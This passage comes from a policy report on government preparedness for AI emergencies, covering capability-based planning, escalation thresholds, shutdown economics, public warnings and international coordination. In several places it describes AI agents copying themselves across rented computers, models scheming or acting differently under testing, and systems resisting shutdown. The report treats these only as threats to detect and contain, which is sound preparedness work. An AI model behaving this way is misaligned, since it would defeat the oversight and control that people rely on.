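- institutions for dealing with it already exist

On this evidence, an AI crisis could make new agreements possible, and governments should have drafts ready. Chatham House neither wants a crisis nor advises waiting for one, but a minister could easily use its argument as an excuse for delay. Its own conditions for agreement are a good reason not to delay, because an AI crisis might not meet them. The cause of an AI emergency might stay unclear for days, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in. The harm might fall on one country while its rival gained. The international institutions are weak, and few people outside the companies have the expertise. An AI crisis might therefore resemble Covid-19 more than the 2008 financial crisis.

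Three cases are also too few to show how often crises lead to good rules. The Hugging Face break-in and the deaths at Minab have so far produced no binding international agreement, and a disaster large enough to force one could kill a great many people. Frightened governments might also write bad rules in a hurry, or leave out countries affected by them. Chatham House says poorer countries were left out in this way after 2008.

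To prepare for the Year 2000 bug, governments that distrusted each other shared information and opened joint centres before anything had failed, because they faced the same deadline and none gained from another's broken computers. Competition over AI makes such cooperation harder, but rivals could still set up an emergency hotline without agreeing on how fast to develop the technology.

### What predicted performance

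| Case | Preparation | Pressure to fix faults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British pandemic planning | Strategy for influenza, large exercises | Weak, with little outside scrutiny | Most lessons from Cygnus incomplete when Covid-19 came |
| South Korea after MERS | Laboratories and isolation rooms | Memory of a real outbreak | Early detection of Covid-19 cases |
| NHS before WannaCry | Plan not tested locally | Weak | Cancelled appointments, late central advice |
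| Year 2000 bug | Repairs and tests | Fixed date, published grades | Few failures, disputed value |
| US banks in 2009 | Common test for 19 banks | Six months to raise capital | Most of the capital gap already closed when results came out |

Paper plans and overall scores were poor guides to preparedness, and exercises alone were not reliable either. Ledesma and colleagues examined individual parts of the index and found no clear link between deaths and whether a country exercised its response plans. The estimate suggested fewer deaths in countries that did, but was too uncertain to rule out no effect. This is unsurprising if the score counts exercises but ignores what happened afterwards, since Britain held plenty of them.

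Deaths were most strongly linked to broader qualities of a country. They were lower where governments were more effective, even after allowing for income, and where people had more confidence in their government. These findings are of limited use to ministers, because nobody can make a whole government more effective in time for the next emergency. The links may also partly reflect other differences between countries, such as inequality or general health.

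Most of the evidence for planning with a wide range of scenarios comes from the failure of narrow ones, such as those behind Britain's influenza strategy and the interest rates in American bank stress tests. South Korea is not a clear example of broad planning, because it had prepared for a coronavirus and then faced one. But a capability that works against several threats partly makes up for preparing for the wrong one. Laboratories that can expand quickly would also have helped against influenza, while Britain's plans for coping with mass deaths did nothing to slow any virus.

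In the Year 2000 work and the bank tests, specific people had to correct identified faults by a deadline they could not ignore. After Cygnus, officials completed 8 of 22 lessons in more than three and a half years. The share of faults found in the last exercise that have since been fixed would be a better measure of a government's readiness for an AI emergency than the number of exercises it has held.

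## What a prepared government would need

A government can fix every fault its last exercise revealed and still be unprepared for a different emergency. Before spending money on AI emergencies, it has to decide which capabilities to build. It must make this choice under deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on how likely the outcomes are, or even on what could happen.

### Why likelihood is a poor guide

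Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. For AI, the likelihood estimates come mostly from experts. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds.

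On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even if everyone took pragmatic precautions: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

These figures summarise beliefs, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and they depend heavily on the definition of a catastrophe. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion would count, and the latter is not far above what the American government spent on relief after Hurricane Katrina. Experts who gave the same percentage may therefore have imagined very different disasters. Forecasting tournaments that counted only far deadlier catastrophes produced estimates between 0.01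 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. An official who has to enter one number in a risk register could justify almost any of these estimates.

It is easier to work out what a government would have to do in a crisis than to estimate how likely the crisis is. For example, if an AI model copied itself onto rented computers, someone would have to notice, find the computers and have the legal power to disconnect them.

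### Rating capabilities against crises

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) turned this idea into a method. Defence and homeland security planners already use capability-based planning, but nobody had seriously applied it to AI before.

The first step is to collect varied scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, they fixed three either-or features in advance and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the features were whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had the technology, and whether the AI acted alone or needed a person's approval. Having to match every combination makes it harder for planners to fill the list with the crisis they already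 worry about.

They then defined each capability as an action on a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. For every pairing of a capability with a scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which Mengesha and colleagues call gates:

- Applicable: does the crisis create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government put it together in time without specific preparation?
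- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it?

Raters also score each capability from 1 to 3 on effectiveness and on side effects. For effectiveness, 1 means the capability makes no noticeable difference and 3 means it changes the course of the crisis. For side effects, 1 means using it takes only money and effort, and 3 means it causes harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger from the crisis.

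A government then picks a decision rule. The no-regret rule looks for capabilities that help in many crises without doing serious damage:

*no-regret score = number of scenarios where the capability is applicable, effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects are at most 2*

The second gate does not affect this score, but it shows which capabilities need work now. There is little reason to spend money beforehand on a capability that any competent government could improvise, even if it scores well.

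### A small example

All the ratings in this table are invented. The first number in each cell is effectiveness and the second is side effects.

| Capability | Hijacked robot fleet | Faulty AI model in hospitals | AI agent copying itself across rented computers | No-regret score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the agencies and companies together within an hour | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 |
| Order a company to switch off its fleet or model | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | Not applicable | 1 |
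| Disconnect data centres | Not applicable | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0 |

Switching off the robots is an acceptable response because it ends the attack, though it leaves them blocking streets. Switching off the hospital model is not acceptable, because it stops the errors but could kill patients in wards that depend on it. Ordering the company to shut down the escaped agent would not work, because the company no longer controls the copies.

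The scores would change under a different rule. If the government counts only capabilities that change the course of a crisis, with effectiveness of 3 and side effects of at most 2, the shutdown order scores 1 and the other two score 0. If it instead counts effective capabilities that nothing can replace, whatever their side effects, disconnecting data centres could score 1, since there may be no other way to stop the agent. Ministers have to choose the rule, because the choice depends on how much damage they will accept to stop a worse disaster.

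The scores also depend on the list of crises. If planners added nine more hijacked-fleet crises with the same ratings, the shutdown order's score would rise from 1 out of 3 to 10 out of 12, although nothing in the world would have changed. The rule does not account for price either, so a $10 billion capability would score the same as a $10,000 one if they worked equally well and had the same side effects.

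### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities because they did not have time to rate them all. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would mean 1,820 pairings, or up to 9,100 separate judgements for one person. They did the rating themselves, and no capability had more than two ratings.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the top two capabilities under most rules. When the team counted only decisive capabilities, cutting off deployed AI systems ranked first, qualifying in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 per cent.

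The pilot also suggested that governments would find it harder to improvise in a loss-of-control crisis than in a cyberattack. In 62 per cent of loss-of-control cases, a government would need a capability it could not put together in time. The figure for cyberattacks was 36 per cent, probably because cyber agencies already exist. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that had built half of them might still fail.

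Mengesha and colleagues say the ranking is tentative, and the breadth of "mobilising institutions" is another reason for caution. Mobilising institutions would help in almost any emergency, so it was likely to score well whoever did the rating. The finding is still useful because coordination costs little, but it doesn't show that coordination matters more than a narrower capability such as finding a stolen model.

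### Britain's assessment and America's list

Britain already rates its ability to respond to other emergencies. In the National Capabilities Assessment, officials judge how well 23 response capabilities would cope with the worst cases the government plans for. In 2026 a dedicated team challenged their conclusions for the first time, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot see which capabilities were rated poorly.

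Mengesha and colleagues consider this assessment the only current way Britain could prepare for sudden AI emergencies, since the country's risk register treats AI as a slow-moving risk. But they found no public body responsible for working out what such emergencies would require. The Government Office for Science has published five scenarios for testing policy (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). They describe how the world might look in 2030, so someone would still have to work out what officials would need to do in each.

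The American experience shows how a narrow set of scenarios can distort a list of capabilities. After the attacks of September 2001, the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 planning scenarios, of which 12 were terrorist attacks and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The Department of Homeland Security listed the tasks each scenario would require, merged them into a list of more than 1,600, and derived the capabilities from about 300 tasks it chose as critical, as GAO explained in 2005.

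The scenarios did not include floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because the council thought responders already knew how to deal with them. State and local officials objected to the emphasis on terrorism. The department replied that the scenarios only had to cover the full range of responses, so their likelihood did not matter. Mengesha and colleagues would agree that likelihood did not matter, but a dozen terrorist attacks are a poor way to cover a wide range of responses. In 2006 Congress passed a law allowing planning scenarios that reflected the relative risk of all hazards.

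Measuring the capabilities proved harder than listing them. The department issued its list in September 2007, but in 2011 auditors found that it had made little progress in measuring preparedness (GAO's *FEMA Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing National Capabilities*). GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) found that the wider system and its grants had helped build some capabilities, but that gaps remained. A list of capabilities for handling AI dangers would need a test for each entry from the start, such as timing how long officials take to reach a robot company at night.

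### Early warning

Officials can prepare for a dangerous new AI capability only if somebody tells them about it. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo written while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, proposed a small office in the Commerce Department to receive reports of such capabilities and pass them on.

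In the memo's example, a company discovers during development that its model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. The company tells the office, which alerts CISA. CISA checks the claim, then arranges for infrastructure companies to use the model to find flaws in their own software and repair them before attackers have a similar one.

The office would cost $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, at $8,000 to $80,000 each. The existing model is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers privately tell a software maker about a flaw so it can issue a fix before they publish. The PHP flaws of October 2026 showed the value of this practice, but they also exposed its weak point when word leaked before the fixes were ready.

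Companies might object that reporting would expose their trade secrets or invite lawsuits. The Federation of American Scientists proposed exempting reports from freedom-of-information requests and giving companies some legal protection. It also expected most reports to come from five to ten companies, so few firms would bear the burden.

Knowing what to report is harder. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including deception and "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to obey. Developers may find these hard to recognise, since a model can behave differently during testing. Hacking ability is easier to demonstrate,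 so a new warning office could start with that.

Reports from developers would also miss much of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore recommends that security agencies set up their own teams to look for misuse, such as attack software written by AI.

### Independent testing

Officials in the European exercises could not check what a developer told them about its own model. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed making the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main source of technical expertise and its lead agency on AI risks. It also called for enough money to do the job. Estimates of the amount needed range from $28 million to nearly $100 million a year. Britain's AI Security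 Institute is the obvious example to follow.

The main dispute is over whether testing should be compulsory. For a RAND report, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts had limited optimism about most of the measures, and over three rounds they grew more sceptical that the measures were feasible. They thought most highly of incentives to find and disclose risks, and of voluntary safety standards. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what among the least promising.

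This is useful evidence of what 24 informed people believed, but it doesn't prove that compulsory testing fails. They judged feasibility as well as desirability, so some may have rated a measure lower because they expected Congress to reject it. They also answered in January and February 2025, long before the Hugging Face break-in, and were asked about preventing catastrophes rather than responding to them.

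CNAS suggests a compromise in which the government relies on voluntary testing for now but writes a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case companies stop cooperating. This would avoid imposing a burden that may prove unnecessary, and officials would not have to draft the rules during a crisis. Neither kind of testing can guarantee that a model is safe. In an emergency, the testers' knowledge of the model may be more useful than the test result.

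### A named lead body

Deciding in advance who takes charge in the first hour of a crisis is one of the cheapest preparations a government can make. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and where possible the section or office within it, which they describe as relatively budget-neutral.

For other emergencies, Britain has the department that handles a subject day to day lead the response. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a similar division of AI threats among federal agencies. The nuclear weapons agency, for example, would lead on AI that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, responsibility would pass to the president and the National Security Council.

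An AI emergency may not fall within any one department's remit. A hijacked fleet of delivery robots would involve transport officials, the police and the cyber agency within minutes. Hallett's Covid-19 inquiry recommended that Britain stop relying on lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole of society, and put the Cabinet Office in charge instead. The government kept lead departments but strengthened the Cabinet Office's role. In a 2025 update, it said its internal plans set out how lead departments and the Cabinet Office divide the work for each catastrophic risk. An AI plan could do the same, with the transport ministry leading if one company's robots fail and the Cabinet Office taking over if hospitals or power stations fail too.

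Plans like this go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Burnham broke up the technology ministry, and a new taskforce that reports to the prime minister took over the government's AI testing institute, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). Warnings may now reach the prime minister faster, but any emergency plan that still names the old ministry will direct people to the wrong place.

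### Escalation thresholds

The lead body also has to know when an incident has become an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and players in several exercises wanted such thresholds.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor first checks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. The assessor then immediately escalates three kinds of event, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its model. For everything else, the assessor considers whether similar incidents share a cause, how severe the harm is, whether it is crossing borders, whether it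 is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss.

Five of the ten incidents tested against the criteria qualified for escalation, two for a lesser alert and three for no international response. One of the three, Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets, served to test the effect of excluding military systems. A government that adopted that exclusion would ignore strikes like the one on Minab.

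Gomez and colleagues also identified four flaws that make existing rules miss incidents, and most have a remedy in another field.

| Flaw | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rule waits for proven harm | Under California's law, stolen weights count only after death, injury or property damage | A list of events that always count, as a single case of smallpox does under global health rules |
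| The rule treats each incident separately | Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak | Adding up incidents with the same cause, as EU rules for banks require |
| Nobody can measure the threshold | The EU's AI Act refers to "serious harm" to health without a scale | Numbers, such as the 100,000 affected clients in the EU's banking rules |
| The rule expects a single event | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible mental health emergencies | An alarm when the rate rises abnormally, as banks have for fraud |

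The last remedy, which Gomez and colleagues call tolerance-based monitoring, needs a reliable baseline. Developers hold most of the data and publish occasional snapshots, using different definitions. Until they agree on what to count, a government cannot tell a real rise from a change in method.

The Hugging Face break-in took place three months after Gomez and colleagues published their criteria, and it would have met the one for lost control. But a threshold can't help until someone detects that it has been crossed, which in this case required OpenAI to know that its agents were responsible.

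A low threshold causes false alarms and a high one causes delay, but using two thresholds reduces the problem. A transport ministry could decide, for example, that the duty officer calls a company if 20 of its robots stop on public roads within 15 minutes, and that 100 stopped robots make it an emergency. A mistaken call wastes only a few minutes, so the first threshold can be low. These numbers are illustrative, and a ministry would have to adjust them after each exercise. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria on ten incidents they had picked, and other assessors might have sorted those incidents differently.

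### Shutting down the right machines

A shutdown plan needs a legal power to order a shutdown, which Britain lacks for AI companies, and an agreement with each large operator about how to carry it out. The agreement would cover who can give the order, who receives it at night, and which groups of machines the company can stop separately. Electricity grids offer a model, since grid operators can cut off some districts when supply runs short and try to spare the lines that feed hospitals.

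The ability to stop only some machines also affects how soon officials can act. Suppose a shutdown would prevent harm *H* if an attack is real, and would itself cause harm *C* whether or not the attack is real. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, a shutdown is worthwhile when:

*p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H*

In a hypothetical case where hijacked robots would do $50 million of damage and stopping every robot in the country would cost $20 million, officials should wait to order a shutdown until they are at least 40 per cent sure of a hijacking. If all the suspect robots are in one district and stopping only those would cost $2 million, officials need to be only 4 per cent sure. Officials who can shut down only the suspect robots can therefore act on much weaker evidence, which is usually all they have in the first hour.

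The strongest objection is that a shutdown may not work on an AI system that resists it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he wants governments to invest immediately in resilience, so that an AI has fewer targets to attack.

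A plan for shutting down robots is still worth having, because it is far more likely to stop a criminal who hijacks a fleet than to stop a superintelligent AI. The shutdown codes would also need strong security.

### Telling the public

If robots are attacking people, the government has to tell the public which ones to avoid. It can use warning systems built for other disasters. During storms in January 2026, Britain's Cabinet Office sent two emergency alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. FEMA's *Core Capability Development Sheets* (2020) also list public information and warning among 32 core capabilities. Preparing these systems for AI emergencies would mostly mean writing and testing messages in advance, which costs little.

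Officials sometimes worry that warnings will frighten people, as nuclear regulators did before Three Mile Island. Specific instructions, such as "Stay indoors until 6 p.m. and keep away from delivery robots," are less likely to frighten people than a general announcement about dangerous AI, because they give people something to do.

AI also now lets anyone fake a convincing video of a minister telling people to evacuate. The strategy against AI-generated disinformation that Horton described would help if it covered false instructions as well as attempts to incite violence. Governments could also tell people in advance where official messages will appear in an emergency, and repeat each message by phone, radio and website. An attacker would then have to compromise all three channels to fool someone who checks them. Britain was planning a public campaign in late 2026 on preparing for emergencies,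 and could include this advice at almost no extra cost.

### Recovery

Preventive measures will sometimes fail, so hospitals, banks and power companies need to be able to work without their AI systems for a while. The Bank of England already requires financial firms to set an impact tolerance, the point at which a disruption would become intolerable. A health ministry could require the same of hospitals. A hospital might decide that it can manage for four hours without the model that schedules its operations, then test this by switching the model off on a quiet Sunday. If staff took nine hours to get the paper system working, the hospital would know that it had to speed up the switch to paper.

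A prepared government would also need to find out what went wrong after an AI incident. CNAS recommends a standing process for reviewing these incidents, and aviation's independent investigators are a good model for it.

The usual objection to spare systems and drills is that they cost money and slow adoption, which could let rival countries get ahead. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) replies that what matters is a country's total gains from AI over many years, minus its losses from accidents. He expects "normal AI accidents" to become routine because companies are putting fast, unpredictable agents into systems already too complicated for anyone to foresee every failure.

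Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $40 billion to accidents. Another adopts AI more cautiously, gaining $80 billion and losing $10 billion. The cautious country is $10 billion better off. But if the first country's accidents cost only $5 billion, it would be well ahead. The argument for caution therefore depends on accidents being frequent and expensive, which Jackson considers plausible but not certain. It is strongest for measures such as keeping backups, which also protect against ordinary cyberattacks.

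### Links between states

An AI emergency may start in one country and do its damage in another. A government can order a data centre on its own territory to disconnect a rogue agent, but if the computers are in another country, it has to ask for that country's help. Countries with few data centres of their own would need the most help.

Chatham House recommends keeping draft agreements ready so that governments don't have to negotiate from scratch during a crisis. Its model is an amendment that added a phase-down of chemicals called HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials led the drafting, and the text was ready years before governments adopted it.

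The ozone example makes the idea look somewhat more promising than it is, because the amendment was added to a working treaty whose members already met regularly. There is no equivalent treaty for AI. A draft could still be useful between a few governments that trust each other, or as an annex to a cyber agreement they already have.

Governments may also fear that sharing information with a rival will reveal their weaknesses. CNAS nevertheless recommends discussing emergency response with adversaries as well as allies. Mengesha and colleagues point out that countries can exchange crisis scenarios drawn from published sources without revealing any intelligence. *Beyond the Binary* recommends joint drills and shared response procedures. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to share information on the dangers of AI, which gives their officials a reason to start. They could begin with a one-page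 document listing whom each government will call, how soon, and what it will tell them.
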